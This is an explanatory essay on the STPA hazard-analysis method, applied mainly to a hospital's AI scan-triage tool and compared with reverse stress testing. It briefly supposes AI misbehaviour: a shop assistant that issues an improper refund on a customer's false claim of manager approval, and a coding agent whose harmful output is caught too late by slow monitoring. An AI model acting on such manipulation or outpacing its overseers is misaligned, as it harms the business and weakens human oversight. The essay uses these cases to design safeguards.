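Leveson and Thomas use the example of a computer that brakes an aircraft automatically after landing. They list four ways in which a control action can lead to a hazard:

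1. The controller withholds the action. The computer doesn't brake while the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing.
2. The controller gives the action. The computer brakes during a normal takeoff.
3. The controller gives the action too early, too late or out of order. The computer starts braking too many seconds after touchdown.
4. The controller stops the action too soon or continues it too long. The computer releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

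Giving an action also counts as unsafe if the amount or direction is wrong. The computer might be right to brake after landing but brake too weakly, or brake harder on one side so that the aircraft turns. Barrett and colleagues shorten this type to giving an action "when unnecessary", which would leave out weak braking.

Only actions with a duration can stop too soon or last too long. If the computer sends separate commands to start and stop braking, neither command has a duration, so the analyst records braking that ends too soon as a stop command sent too early.

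Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible because a controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst who considers all four types can still miss an unsafe action by not thinking of the circumstances that make it unsafe.

### What a complete entry contains

In the handbook, an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and a link to at least one hazard. For example, the braking computer (controller) gives (type) the brake command (action) during a normal takeoff (context), which can slow the aircraft when it is too late to abandon the takeoff (hazard).

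The context is the part people most often get wrong. An analyst at the hospital might write, "The managers lower the flagging threshold, and a radiologist reads an urgent scan too late." This entry has a result where the context should be, so it doesn't distinguish a dangerous change from a harmless one. A corrected version is:

- UCA-1: The imaging managers lower the flagging threshold when the queue of flagged scans is near capacity. [H-1]

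Writing "when the managers wrongly believe that the radiologists can keep up" would also be a mistake, because lowering the threshold when the queue is nearly full is dangerous whatever the managers believe. Their belief is a possible cause, and causes belong in the fourth step.

An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. A radiologist might notice an urgent scan far down the queue, but STPA assumes the worst case, in which nobody does. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to the most advanced AI models, also leaves existing mitigations out of this step. The list shows what people should prevent, but not how likely it is.

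If an action seems dangerous but doesn't lead to any listed hazard, the list may be incomplete. If it does lead to a listed hazard, the analyst can turn it into a constraint on the controller, such as "the managers must not lower the threshold when the queue is near capacity".

### Generating the contexts

John Thomas, who later co-wrote the handbook, developed a procedure for finding contexts systematically in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012). His example is a program that opens and closes train doors.

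The analyst chooses a controller and one of its actions, such as opening a train's doors, then uses the hazards to work out which conditions matter. The doors must not open while the train is moving or is away from a platform, and passengers must be able to get out in an emergency. The variables are therefore whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. Each combination of their values is a context. For each context, the analyst decides whether opening the doors would be hazardous at any time, or only if the command came too early or too late.

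Analysts need to assess withholding an action separately from giving it. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) describes a version of STPA in which analysts judge every context twice, once with the action given and once with it withheld. They then join the hazardous conditions with AND and OR to write constraints for the software.

A control action with k yes-or-no variables has 2^k contexts and requires twice as many judgments. Four variables give 16 contexts, and ten give 1,024. When variables have more than two values, the analyst finds the number of contexts by multiplying together the number of values for each variable. The first draft of the hospital's diagram has eight control actions, so ten yes-or-no variables for each would produce 8,192 contexts.

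Software can generate these lists, and *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes a tool, PASTA, that supports such tables. Thomas points out that the generated list contains more than the truly hazardous actions, so engineers only have to remove entries, not add them. That holds only for the variables they started with, because combining those variables cannot produce contexts that depend on one nobody thought of.

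### Pruning the table

Analysts can shorten a table by merging rows when a variable makes no difference. Thomas's table for *not* opening the train doors adds a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway, but covers all 16 contexts in five rows. One row covers eight of them, since keeping the doors closed on a moving train is safe regardless of the other three variables.

Another row in the same table shows how pruning can lose information. It covers a train stopped away from a platform with no emergency, and keeping the doors closed is marked as not hazardous whether or not someone is in the doorway. But one of the merged contexts is a passenger trapped in the doors between stations, and the first hazard on Thomas's list is doors closing on a person. Keeping the doors closed may still be the right choice, because opening them might drop the passenger onto the track, but someone reading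 the merged row would not know there was a choice to make.

Thomas better handles the case of an emergency on a moving train, where opening the doors could injure passengers and keeping them closed could trap them. He marks opening the doors as hazardous, records the assumption that passengers can escape into the next car, and suggests looking for solutions outside the door controller. It is safer to judge every context before merging any, and to record the reason for each merger.

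### The tool flags a scan

At the hospital, flagging a scan moves it ahead of all unflagged scans on the reading list but behind any flagged earlier. Suppose urgent scans must be read within an hour and the radiologists on duty read 12 scans an hour. The queue of flagged scans then has 12 places, because a thirteenth scan would be finished late. The queue is near capacity when it has at most one place left.

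Two variables seem relevant to H-1, the hazard of reading an urgent scan too late: whether the scan is urgent and whether the queue is near capacity. They combine into four contexts, which require eight judgments.

| Scan | Queue of flagged scans | If the tool flags the scan | If the tool doesn't flag the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Has room | Safe | H-1: the scan waits behind every flagged scan |
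| Urgent | Near capacity | H-1: the next urgent scan may be late | H-1: this scan may be late |
| Not urgent | Has room | Safe | Safe |
| Not urgent | Near capacity | H-1: an urgent scan may lose the last place | Safe |

"Urgent" refers here to the patient's actual condition, not to the tool's score. The table produces two entries that concern the tool's own errors:

- UCA-2: The tool doesn't flag a scan when the scan is urgent. [H-1]
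- UCA-3: The tool flags a scan when the scan isn't urgent and the queue is near capacity. [H-1]

When an urgent scan arrives and the queue is near capacity, neither flagging the scan nor leaving it unflagged is safe. Flagging it is still better, but only more radiologists or fewer non-urgent scans in the queue would remove the hazard.

UCA-3 poses a different problem because flagging a non-urgent scan is safe or hazardous depending on the queue, and the tool receives only images. Thomas argues that engineers can't design a controller to act safely if it lacks the values that safety depends on. A context table therefore also lists the information a controller needs.

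The tool could also flag an urgent scan too late for a radiologist to read it within the hour, which adds an entry under timing. Flagging a scan too early seems harmless. A flag has no duration, so the type for actions stopped too soon or applied too long has no entries. Leveson and Thomas allow a type to be empty, but they advise checking any type that seems not to apply.

### The managers lower the threshold

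A lower threshold stays in force until somebody raises it again. The change has an amount and a duration, so all four types apply.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-4: The managers don't lower the threshold when the tool is leaving urgent scans unflagged and the queue has room. [H-1] |
| Given | UCA-1: The managers lower the threshold when the queue is near capacity. [H-1] |
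| Given, by too much | UCA-5: The managers lower the threshold so far that the tool flags scans faster than the radiologists on duty can read them. [H-1] |
| Too early | UCA-6: The managers lower the threshold before the extra radiologists it requires have started work. [H-1] |
| Lasts too long | UCA-7: The managers keep the lower threshold in place after the number of radiologists falls for the night. [H-1] |

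UCA-5 is unsafe even when the queue starts short. Suppose the tool flags 8 scans an hour during the busy part of the day, and a lower threshold raises this to 14. The radiologists still read 12 an hour, so the queue grows by 2 an hour. It is full after five hours if it starts with 2 scans, or after half an hour if it starts with 11. While the queue fills, the radiologists never reach the unflagged scans, including any urgent ones that the tool missed.

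The dangerous queue length also depends on the rota. If one radiologist works at night and reads 6 scans an hour, the queue can safely hold only 6 scans. A queue of 8 is safe in the afternoon but too long at night, even though the tool hasn't changed. Policy changes can also alter the risk. If doctors shortened the time limit to 30 minutes, the daytime queue could safely hold only 6 scans too. If managers made flags advisory, a radiologist could skip an obviously non-urgent scan, so an unnecessary flag would do less harm.

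Rismani and colleagues found that the third step needed little modification for AI, but that social and organisational context often mattered more than technical timing in determining whether an action was missing, mistimed or too long. Engineers can specify how many seconds after touchdown an aircraft's brakes must engage, but the hospital's equivalent time limit changes with every shift. An entry therefore has to state which staffing and policies it assumes, and somebody has to review it when those change.

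Rismani and colleagues also sort the unsafe control actions they found into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination. Some of their examples, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements, are closer to causes than to actions. That example would fit the five-part form better if it specified who sends the requirements, what was missing from them, and when that mattered.

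### Judging many flags together

Engineers can program a braking computer never to brake during a normal takeoff, but they can't make a learned model flag every urgent scan, because it will get some scans wrong. *RL-STPA* (2026), which concerns AI trained by trial and error, makes the more general point that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA for trained neural networks.

Suppose the hospital's tool misses 5% of urgent scans, and 40 urgent scans arrive each day. It will miss two a day on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. UCA-2 therefore happens on most days. A useful constraint has to limit how often the tool misses urgent scans over some period, and a person or another program has to catch the ones it misses.

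The context table marks each unnecessary flag as safe while the queue has room, but enough of them will fill it. The handbook allows a context to include a controller's previous actions, and queue length depends on earlier flags. An analyst who includes queue length as a variable can therefore detect this problem while judging flags one at a time.

That doesn't work for H-3, the hazard of unequal waits. Suppose an analyst adds a variable for which of two groups a patient belongs to, which doubles the contexts to eight. A missed urgent scan leads to H-1 in either group, so the new variable seems to make no difference, and the analyst may prune it. But if the tool misses 2 of 40 urgent scans in one group and 8 of 40 in the other, patients in the second group will tend to wait longer. No single missed scan shows this, so the entry has to describe a pattern:

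- UCA-8: The tool leaves a larger share of urgent scans unflagged in one group of patients than in another over the same period. [H-3]

With only 40 urgent scans in each group, a difference between 2 misses and 8 could still be due to chance, so the hospital may need months of data to detect unequal treatment. It can't wait that long to check the queue, which fills up in five hours in the example above.

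## Tracing how an unsafe action comes about

In the fourth step of STPA, analysts ask why sensible managers would lower the flagging threshold when the queue is near capacity (UCA-1). They also look for ways the same harm could happen even if the managers choose correctly.

### Four places to look

Analysts used to do this step rather informally, and beginners often got stuck. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, gave it a fixed form. The analyst takes one unsafe control action and checks four places in the control loop, which correspond to four classes of scenario:

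- **Unsafe decision:** the controller receives correct information and acts unsafely anyway.
- **Flawed feedback:** the information doesn't adequately show the context that makes the action unsafe.
- **Altered command:** the controller chooses correctly, but the controlled process receives something else.
- **Unexpected response:** the controlled process receives the right command but behaves as if it had received the wrong one.

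Suppose an online shop's AI assistant can issue refunds, and the unsafe control action is "the assistant issues a refund when the customer has kept the goods."

| Class | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Unsafe decision | The warehouse record correctly shows that nothing has come back. The assistant issues the refund because the customer claims that a manager approved it. |
| Flawed feedback | The warehouse record shows a return, because the courier scanned an empty box. |
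| Altered command | The assistant withholds the refund, but a separate complaints program sends the payment system a refund order. |
| Unexpected response | The payment system receives no refund order but pays anyway, because it automatically refunds any dispute left open for ten days. |

If the unsafe action is withholding a refund that the shop owes, the last two rows are reversed. The assistant correctly orders the refund, but the order never reaches the payment system, or it arrives and the payment system doesn't pay because the customer's card has expired.

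How an event is classified depends on which controller the analyst is examining. Rismani and colleagues list an insulin pump's failure to release the required dose as an unsafe control action by the pump. For the learning program that ordered the dose, the same failure is an unexpected response.

One accident can also involve several classes. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly that the switches detecting weight on the wheels didn't activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which use engine power to slow the aircraft, didn't deploy when the pilots commanded them to. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as usual and increased engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit an embankment. Increasing the power was a new unsafe control action, and it needs its own scenarios.

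### Looking for causes when nothing is broken

In each class, analysts look for causes that involve a broken part and causes that don't. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, suggests a way to find the second kind, with the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Suppose the computer receives a touchdown signal while the lander is still in the air. If the sensor is working as specified, something must have shaken the leg hard enough to trigger it. The analyst can ask the engineers what could shake a leg during the descent, and someone who knows the legs might answer that unfolding them would.

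Thomas knew the answer when he wrote the example. But the question is more specific than asking how a sensor might fail, and JPL's experts could have asked it, since their fault tree already included a premature touchdown signal.

The same accident also involved an unsafe decision, because the software relied on its stored touchdown value after the sensors were reading correctly again. Filtering out brief signals would have fixed the feedback, and requiring a current touchdown signal before shutdown would have fixed the decision. Either change would probably have prevented this shutdown, but an analyst who stopped at the faulty signal would have found only the filter.

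For unsafe decisions, Thomas has analysts ask about the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, interpretation of its inputs, current operating mode and any other information it received. Barrett and colleagues offer causal prompts written for AI. Analysts often have to get the answers from people who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project. For a learned model, the analyst may have to vary the inputs and see when the decision changes.

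Thomas reports that the scheme he developed has revealed overlooked scenarios in every application so far, although it takes longer to teach. But analysts might well find something new on a second look at a system, whatever method they use.

### Feedback that arrives but misleads

Sometimes the feedback doesn't exist. Rismani and colleagues often found it missing between teams, such as when developers train a model on data that another group collected earlier. Flaws in feedback are harder to notice when the controller does receive some.

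*Delayed* feedback is correct but arrives too late to use. Carlucci and colleagues consider a safety team that shuts down a coding agent only after the agent has produced harmful output. The warning may have been held up on its way to the team, or the team may have received it promptly and then spent too long getting approval. Faster monitoring would shorten the wait for the warning but not the wait for approval. To prevent a hazard, the whole loop has to be fast enough:

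time for feedback + time to decide + time for the action to take effect < time for the hazard to develop

The hospital's queue can fill in five hours, so a monthly figure can't prevent it from filling, however accurate the figure is.

Too many low-value signals can also lead people to overlook important ones. Rismani and colleagues describe how clinicians could ignore or turn off a sepsis alert that raises too many low-value alarms. Something similar could happen at the hospital, which averages 40 urgent scans a day, or about 1.7 an hour. When the tool flags 8 scans an hour, roughly one flag in five marks an urgent scan. At 14 flags an hour, it is about one in nine, and radiologists may start to take flags less seriously even though every urgent scan is still flagged.

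*Stale* feedback was correct once, but the controller keeps relying on it after conditions have changed. A queue display might freeze at four scans when its connection drops, while the real queue grows to 12. A sensitivity figure can also become stale if the vendor measured it on an earlier version of the model. Faster delivery wouldn't help in either case. The display needs to show when it last updated and go blank if the data are too old, and the sensitivity figure should be labeled with the model version it applies to.

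Feedback can also be accurate and current but *measure the wrong quantity*. In the COMPAS example of Rismani and colleagues, the judge gets a predicted score but no feedback on the quality of the data entered. The hospital's managers see only the tool's sensitivity, which is calculated only from urgent scans. A tool that flagged every scan would have a sensitivity of 100%, but its flags would be useless. The queue's length depends on all the flags, including the unnecessary ones.

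### How one missed patient leads to several late ones

Suppose the tool fails to flag a head scan that shows a bleed, and no radiologist reads it for three hours. The managers review the case and see in their monthly report that the tool's sensitivity is 95%, which means two missed scans a day. They lower the threshold. The next report shows 97.5%, or one missed scan a day, and the managers conclude that the change worked.

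During the busy part of the day, however, the queue now grows as in the example for UCA-5, from 2 scans to its limit of 12 in five hours. If the busy period lasts eight hours, the queue reaches 18, and the radiologists finish a newly flagged scan after about 95 minutes instead of within the hour. If urgent scans arrive evenly through the day, about five arrive in the last three hours of the busy period, and the radiologists read them late.

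So the managers have prevented about one missed scan a day and caused about five late readings. Some doctors might accept this trade-off, because a missed scan can wait for many hours, while these readings are at most 35 minutes late. But the scan the tool still misses may also wait longer, since the radiologists have less time for unflagged scans. The managers didn't weigh any of this because their figures don't show the delays.

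If one of the late readings harms a patient, the managers may lower the threshold again, which would make the queue longer still.

The analyst can record this as a loss scenario:

- LS-1: The queue is near capacity, but the managers don't know this because the only figure they receive is the tool's sensitivity. After the tool misses an urgent scan, they lower the threshold. [UCA-1]

The other three classes each suggest another explanation:

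- LS-2 (unsafe decision): The managers know that the queue is nearly full but lower the threshold anyway, because the missed patient's family has complained and nobody has complained about the queue.
- LS-3 (altered command): The managers leave the threshold alone, but a technician restores an old settings file that contains a lower one.
- LS-4 (unexpected response): The threshold stays the same, but a vendor update raises the model's scores, so the tool flags more scans.

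### When the model or its use changes

LS-4 is an example of a class that Rismani and colleagues propose adding for AI, which covers losses that occur when retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards. They argue that analysts using traditional STPA don't typically consider such losses, because those analysts apply the method to systems with fixed capabilities.

Most such cases fit Thomas's classes. If the vendor doesn't announce an update, the managers lack feedback about the change. If the vendor announces it but the managers keep relying on old test results, their process model is out of date. The same applies if they extend the tool from adults to children and assume it works equally well. Thomas's older diagrams of possible causes include "changes over time" in the controlled process and incorrect adaptation by the controller.

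The proposal is more useful when a change gives a system new actions. Suppose an update lets the hospital's tool draft reports as well as flag scans. The managers' process model would be out of date. The control structure would be too, because it has no arrow for drafting a report, and so would the list of unsafe control actions built from it. Analysts start the fourth step from that list, so they wouldn't find a scenario in which a radiologist signs a draft that omits a bleed. Rismani and colleagues mention in their own guide that generative systems may develop new control actions.

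The proposed class is therefore more a reason to return to the second and third steps than a separate kind of cause. It is still a useful reminder, because an update can change a learned model in ways its release notes don't describe.

Carlucci and colleagues instead address the problem in the first step, where they list a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities as a hazard. The company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. The researchers also used a different method, which studies how normal variations in people's work combine, and found that replacing a model can change behaviour overnight while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old model.

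### From a scenario to a requirement

Rismani and colleagues' guide doesn't cover writing requirements. Thomas has analysts consider changes anywhere in the control loop, including new feedback, new responsibilities and different decision rules. For LS-1, the obvious change is to show the managers the queue. In LS-2 they already know about the queue, so the hospital also needs a rule about when they may lower the threshold.

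A useful requirement has a named owner, a measurable limit and a test. "Managers should consider workload before changing the threshold" would be a weak rule because it doesn't specify which manager is responsible, how much workload is too much, or how anyone could check. The figures below are illustrative.

| Requirement | Owner | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1: The managers can see how many flagged scans are waiting. [LS-1] | Imaging systems administrator | The figure is never more than 5 minutes old; the display shows "unknown" if it is. | Disconnect the data feed on a test system and time how long the display takes to show "unknown". |
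| R-2: Nobody lowers the threshold unless the queue has room for the extra flags. [LS-1, LS-2, LS-3] | Head of imaging | At least three places remain free in every shift. | Replay the past month's scans at the proposed threshold with the planned staffing. |
| R-3: The hospital adds a radiologist when the queue is close to full. [LS-1 to LS-4] | Duty manager | When three places remain, the duty manager decides within 15 minutes, and the radiologist starts within another 30. | Run an unannounced drill every three months. |
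| R-4: The vendor checks each update before installing it. [LS-4] | Vendor's release manager | The new version flags at least as many urgent scans, and no more than 5% more scans in total. | Run both versions on the past month's scans. |

The time limits satisfy the inequality for delayed feedback. R-1 allows 5 minutes for feedback, and R-3 allows 15 for the decision and 30 for the radiologist to start, a total of 50 minutes. At 2 extra scans an hour, the three remaining places take 90 minutes to fill, so the loop is fast enough. It would be too slow if the queue grew by more than 3.6 scans an hour.

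R-2 would have blocked the managers' original change. With 14 flags and 12 readings an hour, the replayed queue would reach the limit after three and a half hours. The managers would have to find more radiologists first or look for another way to catch missed scans. R-2 still allows them to lower the threshold when the queue has room, since keeping it too high can also be unsafe (UCA-4).

A technician who restores an old settings file may not know about R-2, so the rule alone is weak protection against LS-3. The hospital could have the tool reject any threshold that the head of imaging hasn't approved. The hospital could test this by loading an old file and checking that the threshold doesn't change.

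### When to stop

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions, which could produce 320 scenarios if each action can be unsafe in four ways and each way has four types of scenario. This total grows in proportion to the number of control actions, not exponentially as the paper warns. The number of detailed causes has no such limit, because an analyst can always ask "why?" again. Carlucci and colleagues grouped candidate scenarios drafted by a language model into general patterns to keep the number manageable.

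Thomas's 2024 version has analysts start with the broad scenarios, look for solutions, and add detail only if they don't find any. The hospital's eight unsafe control actions would give 32 broad scenarios. Having the tool reject unapproved thresholds would address LS-3 whether the lower threshold came from a technician, the vendor or an intruder, so the analyst wouldn't need a separate scenario for each source. Analysts may accept a broad solution too easily, though. For LS-1, they might settle on training the managers better, even though trained managers still wouldn't see the queue.

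Another of Thomas's rules prevents duplicate work. When analysts examine an unsafe decision, they stop once they have identified the information that would explain it. They examine where that information came from under the flawed-feedback class.

Reviewers can check that every unsafe control action has scenarios in all four classes, with and without broken parts. This shows that the analyst looked everywhere in the loop, but not that they found every cause. Lists of common causes can also make an analysis seem complete when it isn't. According to JASA's *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由*, an article on why STPA's terminology changed, Leveson said in a 2015 discussion in Japan that the older term, "hazard causal factor", had been a mistake because it encouraged people to treat the causes of accidents as a checklist. The handbook uses "loss scenario" instead.

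As a practical rule, the analyst can stop asking "why?" when the answer would no longer change a requirement or its owner. The hospital's managers see only sensitivity because the vendor's contract specifies only that figure. This is useful to know because the hospital can renegotiate the contract to include data on the queue. The contract may specify only sensitivity because someone copied it from another hospital, but knowing that wouldn't change R-1, so the analyst can stop there.

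## One failure worked backward in two ways

STPA led the hospital's analysts from late readings back to the managers who lowered the flagging threshold. A reverse stress test also works backward from a failure, so an analyst could run one on the same hospital and see whether it leads to the same place. The following comparison is constructed. Its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they replace the ones used for the hospital so far:

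- The hospital takes 1,000 scans a day, of which 20 are urgent.
- The radiologists can read 120 flagged scans a day within the one-hour limit.
- They pick flagged scans in random order and reach unflagged scans only after the limit has passed.
- The hospital has failed if the radiologists read fewer than 60% of urgent scans in time.

In the earlier examples, radiologists took flagged scans in order of arrival. An overloaded department does better with random order, because the radiologists still reach some new scans quickly, whereas in order of arrival every new scan would wait behind a queue that was already too long.

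### A more sensitive tool and a worse result

The example needs one more measure besides sensitivity. A tool's *specificity* is the share of non-urgent scans that it correctly leaves unflagged. With 20 urgent scans and 980 others, the daily number of flags is:

flagged scans = 20 × sensitivity + 980 × (1 − specificity)

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calculate the flow of flagged scans the same way in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023).

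At 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the tool flags 16 urgent scans and 98 others. The radiologists read all 114 in time, so 80% of urgent scans are read on time.

The managers then lower the threshold, which raises sensitivity to 90% and reduces specificity to 80%. The tool now flags 214 scans, of which 18 are urgent and 196 are not. The radiologists can read only 120 of these in time, about 56%. That covers about 10 of the 18 flagged urgent scans, so only 50.5% of all urgent scans are read on time. The tool misses fewer urgent scans than before, but the hospital fails to read almost half of them on time.

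The table fills in the settings between these two by assuming that each one-point gain in sensitivity lowers specificity by one point. In a real tool, the trade-off would follow a curve rather than a straight line.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged scans a day | Urgent scans on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 114 | 80.0% |
| 82% | 88% | 134 | 73.4% |
| 84% | 86% | 154 | 65.5% |
| 86% | 84% | 174 | 59.3% |
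| 88% | 82% | 194 | 54.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 214 | 50.5% |

The harm comes from the extra false flags, not from higher sensitivity itself. One threshold controls both sensitivity and specificity, so raising sensitivity also doubles the false flags, from 98 to 196. If a tool had 100% sensitivity and kept 90% specificity, it would flag 118 scans, and the radiologists would read every urgent scan in time.

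### How real reading rooms compare

The time a triage tool saves depends heavily on the department using it. In the 2023 model by Thompson and colleagues, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity saved patients with the disease about 2 minutes in a quiet clinic with one radiologist and about an hour in a busy clinic.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) checked a model of this kind in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, using 11,252 chest scans from one medical center. The scans were taken before and after the center introduced a tool that flags suspected blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had predicted savings of 29.6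 and 2.1 minutes, which were reasonably close to the observed changes.

They also varied the tool's threshold in the model. As the tool flagged more scans, the time saved rose, levelled off and then fell, because wrongly flagged scans moved ahead of scans from patients who had clots. A tool that flagged everything saved no time. The direction of the effect in the constructed example therefore agrees with a model that did well on real data. But the medical center used the tool at only one setting, so nobody observed the fall in practice.

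The constructed example exaggerates the problem for a single tool. With the inputs Thompson and colleagues used, the tool would flag only about 5 of every 1,000 exams in the queue, compared with 114 in the constructed hospital, because it examined one kind of chest scan and the same radiologists read many other kinds. One such tool probably couldn't overwhelm a department.

Using several AI triage tools together might delay patients with urgent conditions that the tools don't cover. The FDA has cleared more than 87 triage tools, according to Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They modelled a single queue of brain scans, with tools for some kinds of stroke. Patients whose condition had a tool waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. The model assumes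 a single radiologist, to show the largest likely gains and delays.

The constructed hospital could have the same problem without changing its threshold. Suppose it buys a second tool, which flags 60 more scans a day for a less urgent condition. The radiologists now have 174 flagged scans a day and time to read only 120, so the share of urgent scans read on time drops from 80% to 55%, even though the first tool performs exactly as it did before.

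### Testing the parts separately

An analyst running a component-based reverse stress test starts from the failure (fewer than 12 of the 20 urgent scans read on time) and lists the parts: the tool, the connection that carries its flags to the reading list, and the radiologists. The analyst then asks how badly each part would have to perform to cause the failure.

This analyst treats the parts as independent, so the calculation is a simple product:

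urgent scans on time = share the tool flags × share of flagged scans the radiologists read in time

At the original setting the radiologists read 100% of flagged scans in time, and the analyst takes this as a fixed property of the radiologists. The hospital then fails in three cases:

- The tool's sensitivity falls below 60%.
- The connection loses more than a quarter of the flags.
- The radiologists' capacity drops so far that they read less than 75% of the 114 flagged scans in time. This would happen if they could read only 85 a day.

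Specificity doesn't appear anywhere, because an unnecessary flag doesn't make the tool miss an urgent scan. For the managers' new setting, the analyst would predict that 90% of urgent scans are read on time. The correct figure is 50.5%, because the radiologists could read all the flagged scans in time only when there were 120 or fewer.

A more careful analyst might add "the radiologists are overloaded" to the list. That would help, but the analyst would probably then look for absent staff or slow readers. At the new setting, the radiologists read 120 flagged scans in time, which is as many as they are supposed to read. To connect the overload with the threshold, the analyst has to ask what fills the queue, which means no longer treating the parts as independent.

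Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, describes banks where separate units tested separate business lines or types of risk. At some banks, retail lenders were cutting back on risky US mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. A firm-wide test should have brought the two groups together. The paper also warns that testing factors individually "may not reveal their potential interaction".

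### Putting the queue into the test

The analyst can repair the reverse stress test by changing one term. Once there are more than 120 flags, the share that the radiologists read in time is 120 divided by the number of flags. The hospital therefore fails when:

sensitivity × 120 ÷ flagged scans < 0.6

Equivalently, the number of flagged scans exceeds 200 × sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity, the limit is 180 flags, made up of 18 urgent scans and 162 false flags, so the hospital fails if specificity falls below about 83.5%. Along the path in the table, failure begins at about 86% sensitivity and 84% specificity, when the tool flags roughly 172 scans a day.

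The analyst has now found the failure that STPA recorded as UCA-5, a threshold so low that the flags outpace the radiologists.

Researchers in finance have built reverse stress tests that include such links. Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, modelled 44 European banks that lend to one another, so that a loss at one bank reduces the value of its lenders' assets. They fixed a final loss for every bank and calculated the smallest outside shock that would produce it. The more the banks had lent to one another relative to their own capital, the smaller the shock had to be. In their formula for identical banks, over two time steps and with losses passed on in full, the measure of the shock's size is 60% lower when each bank has lent the others an amount equal to its capital than when it has lent them nothing.

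Grigat and Caccioli put the lending between banks into their model at the start, rather than discovering it by working backward. They had to estimate who lent to whom from each bank's totals.

### Does working backward matter?

An ordinary stress test of the hospital, which works forward, would also find the failure if it included the queue. The analyst would enter 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity and get 50.5%. The component-based test works backward but misses the failure. In this example, finding the failure depends on whether the model includes the coupling between the threshold and the queue.

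The direction of the analysis still matters in practice. Working forward finds the failure only if someone thinks to try the new setting, whereas working backward from a model that includes the queue gives the whole range of settings that fail, including ones nobody has proposed.

Reverse stress tests can therefore find interaction failures, as STPA does, unless they treat the parts as independent. Bank supervisors expect more than that. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) notes that in their 2009 principles, supervisors expected reverse stress tests to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks". The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Stress testing* (2026), tells banks to consider interactions between types of risk when they build their models. A particular bank or hospital may not manage to do this.

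### What STPA adds

An analyst can include the queue only after realizing that it matters. STPA has the analyst ask when lowering the threshold is dangerous and what the managers need to know before they lower it. Both questions lead toward the queue, though an analyst could still overlook it. The basic instruction to start from a failure and look for causes includes neither question.

STPA also explains why the managers would choose a setting that makes the hospital fail. As in LS-1, they see only the tool's sensitivity. That rises from 80% to 90%, while the number of urgent scans on time falls from 16 a day to about 10.

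In the reverse stress test's equations, the new setting is just a pair of numbers, and a reader might reasonably object that no sensible manager would pick them. Boards and senior managers at banks often dismissed extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible, according to the Basel Committee's 2009 account. A loss scenario from STPA gives the hospital's board a reason to take the numbers seriously.

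### What the reverse stress test adds

STPA doesn't show how far the managers can lower the threshold. H-1, the hazard of a late reading, occurs every day even at the original setting, because the tool misses 4 of the 20 urgent scans. The reverse stress test gives a figure, about 172 flags a day, and also shows that results start to get worse above 120.

That first figure depends on how the hospital defines failure. If failure meant fewer than 75% of urgent scans on time, it would begin at a sensitivity of only about 82%. If it meant fewer than 50%, the managers' new setting would pass by half a percentage point. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, points out that a firm can fail well before its money runs out, for example when other firms lose confidence and refuse to deal with it. Similarly, doctors might stop relying on the imaging department long before it reaches the 60% line,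 so the hospital should ask them before choosing a number.

A reverse stress test can also help rank the ways of failing. Grigat and Caccioli do this by looking for the smallest shock that causes failure. For the hospital, sensitivity would have to fall by more than 20 points, or the radiologists' capacity by almost 30%, but lowering the threshold is enough once it raises sensitivity by about 6 points. The comparison is rough because these changes aren't measured on a common scale. Another approach, which *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* describes as dominant in the quantitative literature, is to look for the most likely combination of conditions given an extreme loss. Lowering the threshold would probably rank first there too, since the managers can do it in an afternoon.

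### When a power supply fails

The component-based method does better when a part breaks. Suppose the tool runs on a server with one power supply. If the supply fails, the tool flags nothing and no urgent scan is on time. An engineer working from a list of parts would find this failure almost immediately and could look up how often such supplies fail.

If the supply is out of action on one day in 500, the hospital will fail about once every 16 months. With a second, independent supply, both would be out on the same day about once in 680 years (250,000 days). The engineer can compare this improvement with the price of a second supply and recommend buying one.

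An analyst using STPA would also find this failure, as a case where the tool's flags never reach the reading list. But STPA doesn't supply a parts list or a failure rate, and the analyst would have to draw a control structure to identify the server's simple dependence on electricity. Older methods describe some kinds of accidents well, and Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank that moisture corrodes until the weakened metal bursts under pressure. Each event leads directly to the next, and engineers can put a barrier between any two of them.

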